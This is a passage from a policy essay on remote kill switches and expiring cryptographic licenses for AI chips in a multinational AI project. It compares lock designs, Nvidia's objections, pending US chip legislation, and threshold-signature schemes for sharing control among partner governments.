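| The host cuts the network | The chips keep running | The chips stop when the license runs out |
| A storm or a ship's anchor cuts the network | The chips keep running | The chips stop when the license runs out, unless someone brings a new one |
| The partners wrongly believe there is a seizure | The chips stop at once | The chips run until the license ends, so the partners have time to notice the mistake |
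| A thief steals the signing key | The thief can stop the chips | The thief can keep seized chips running |

The Forethought plan does not specify which of these designs its kill switches would use. If the chips run until they receive a stop signal, the United States could keep those in its own datacenters running by disconnecting them from the network.

Licenses make ordinary failures more costly. Based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of revenue, a one-gigawatt campus would lose about $65 million for each day its chips stood idle. Operators would therefore want long licenses, but a host that seized a site just after a renewal could use the chips until the license expired. Even a week of use would be valuable, since 1 percent of the servers in Epoch AI's hypothetical datacenters could generate about 1.5 trillion tokens in that time.

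Short-lived licenses are less risky if people can deliver them without the network. A typical digital signature is 64 bytes, so signatures for a million chips would fit on a memory stick. After a cable failure, a courier could carry the chips' requests out and bring the signed licenses back. The host could stop the courier, but doing so would confirm that it was seizing the site.

### Designs for a chip lock

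In a 2026 survey of 20 ways to govern AI hardware, Ansari rates built-in off-switches as needing research and development, meaning they look technically plausible but have no working prototype. One design he describes, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of circuitry that the chip can't work without.

To renew its license, a block generates a random number and sends it out. The licensing authority returns a signed message that includes the number. The block checks the signature against a public key permanently built into the chip at the factory and, if it is valid, adds to an allowance that shrinks with every calculation. A host can't reuse an old license because the random number changes each time. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its piece of circuitry and the chip fails. Ten thousand of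 these blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of the transistors on an H100.

A lock that counts calculations doesn't need a clock, which a host might be able to slow down. But the allowance of calculations doesn't shrink while a chip is off, so a host could save what is left for the work it values most.

Petrie and several colleagues have also proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, in which a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. It could enforce more complicated rules than an off-switch could, such as a limit on the size of a training run. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the system could erase its secrets or blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. A false alarm could therefore destroy a working chip, whereas a chip whose license had lapsed could start again with a new license.

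FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version of it is feasible, though they expect early versions to be less secure. Ansari thinks one enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but a single flaw in the enclosure could defeat the whole lock. Nobody has published measurements of how much FlexHEG would slow the chip.

RAND, an American research institute, has described a milder scheme called offline licensing, in which a chip slows to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expires. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can pay to turn on later, so the basic idea is commercially practical. But 1 percent may be too high a limit for a large datacenter. If a host seized all the servers in Epoch AI's example, together they could still do as much work as 1 percent of them at full speed. If the host could also read the model, it could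 run the equivalent of about 50,000 instances, although each would respond much more slowly.

Locks on chips have one advantage over encrypted weights. A host that breaks the protection on one server may obtain the whole model, but it has to break the lock on every chip it wants to use. A laboratory that could unlock one chip a day by physically altering it would need almost three centuries to unlock 100,000 chips. But a software flaw or a stolen signing key could let the host unlock them all at once.

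Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such locks, and another four years to get enough locked chips into use. The adoption estimate may be too pessimistic. If every new chip had a lock and the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips without locks would make up 40 percent of the stock after one year and 16 percent after two. Still, a company that began work now would probably not sell its first locked chips before the middle of 2028.

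### Nvidia's objections and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia designs most of the chips that would need these locks, and it opposes kill switches. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, the company says its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argues that hackers could exploit them and that a single weakness could compromise a whole system. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read the messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

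The security argument is a good one against a kill switch controlled by one company, because anyone who stole the key could shut down hospitals and laboratories around the world. A license system would have a similar weakness if an attacker could disable the servers that issue the licenses. The parking-brake comparison is less persuasive for a joint project, because the partners would all have agreed to the lock before buying the chips.

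Foreign buyers may suspect a lock even where there is none. China's internet regulator claimed that Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, had a backdoor, and demanded documents about it, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied the claim.

Nvidia has become more willing to track its chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia says the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and can verify where they are. It describes the program that customers install as read-only, so the program can report on a machine but not change its settings.

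Congress is also concentrating on smuggling. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act left open the possibility of remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a later version offered in the House, is much more cautious. It would require exporters to have a way, such as site inspections, company statements or signals that show a chip's location, to verify that AI chips had not gone to forbidden destinations. It specifies that nothing in the section directs the commerce secretary to require a kill switch or hardware changes for location checks. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States.

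The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

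The act was close to passing in early December. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed it and two other chip bills on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). His was the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the three bills to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the defense bill with the three bills attached.

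Tracking chips' locations would do almost nothing against a host government, because seized chips usually stay where they are. It would help only if the host moved the chips, or if they were designed to stop working when nobody could verify their location, which would in effect be an expiring license.

A separate bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). That might let an American company stop its own model in a foreign datacenter, but a host that had erased the machines and installed another model could ignore the switch.

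### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

The closest thing to a working lock on industrial equipment may be in Taiwan's chip factories. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could remotely disable TSMC's most advanced lithography machines if China invaded. Its unnamed sources said that ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this, and that the Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion.

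Nobody has tried the switch in a war, and the report did not explain whether the machines need a signal to stop or to keep running. If they need a signal to stop, an invader might block it by cutting Taiwan's undersea cables early. The machines also need frequent maintenance and parts from ASML, so they would probably not produce chips for long without the company.

Taiwan has good reason to tolerate this arrangement because the switch is meant for use against an invader. A lock on a datacenter in an allied country would target the host's own government, which would have to approve the lock before construction.

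### Who signs the licenses

If Nvidia held the signing key, it could stop a seizure by Norway, or any other host country except the US, by refusing to renew the chips' licenses. It would be much less able to stop a seizure by the US, which has nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute. The US government could order Nvidia, as an American company, to keep signing for datacenters in Texas. It could also order Nvidia to stop signing for datacenters abroad, shutting them down without sending anyone there.

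America's allies accepted a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons. The United States kept the codes even for weapons on allied aircraft, but it also owned those weapons. Countries that had paid for half of an AI project would have less reason to let the American government decide whether their own machines worked. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets one government disable their chips.

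Petrie and his colleagues propose that a license should need approval from all of an agreed group of governments, or from a majority. The governments could use a threshold signature, in which each holds a share of the signing key and enough of them together can produce a valid signature without ever assembling the key in one place. The chip only has to check the final signature. Ansari rates control by several parties as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a government fails to respond.

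If six of the nine founding governments had to sign each renewal, the United States could keep seized chips running only if five others signed. Accidental outages would rarely block a renewal. If each government's server were offline 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, a renewal would fail about once in 800,000 attempts, compared with about once in 12 if all nine had to sign.

Deliberate refusal to renew the licenses is a much bigger problem. Any four founders could let the licenses lapse shortly before an important training run finished, and demand a concession for renewing them. This threat is more powerful than withholding a key to the weights, because machines that have already loaded the weights can keep running, whereas every machine's license eventually runs out. The founders could sign separately for each country's chips, so that a dispute with the United States would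 not also stop datacenters in Japan, but four of them could still blackmail the United States by refusing to renew the licenses for its chips.

They could reduce this danger by dividing the chips among the signers. Suppose half the project's chips are in the United States, and half of those need licenses, with each of the other eight founders licensing an equal share. Any one founder could then stop only a sixteenth of the American chips. If all eight refused to sign after a seizure, the United States would keep a quarter of the project's compute. If its compute grew 2.5 times a year, it would need 18 months to get back to the project's old total, instead of the nine it would need with all its chips working. This lock would be weaker than one that stopped every chip, but it would limit the damage any one partner could do.

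The partners would need the same locks on most commercial chips in the United States. Otherwise, the American government could requisition those chips. This requirement is the opposite of the exemption in Huizenga's amendment.

The partners would also have to make sure the chips accepted no other key. An American designer could add a second key for its own government, which would be very hard to find among billions of transistors. Petrie and his colleagues recommend open-source designs for the processor that enforces the rules, so that outsiders can inspect them. The partners would still need to take apart a random sample of finished chips to confirm that the factory had followed the design.

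If a founder later left the project, the others could divide the signing key into new shares without changing the chips. But the old shares would still work together, so the remaining founders would have to trust enough of the original holders to destroy theirs. If someone stole the whole key, nobody could fix the chips already in use, because the public key is built into them at the factory and can't be replaced.
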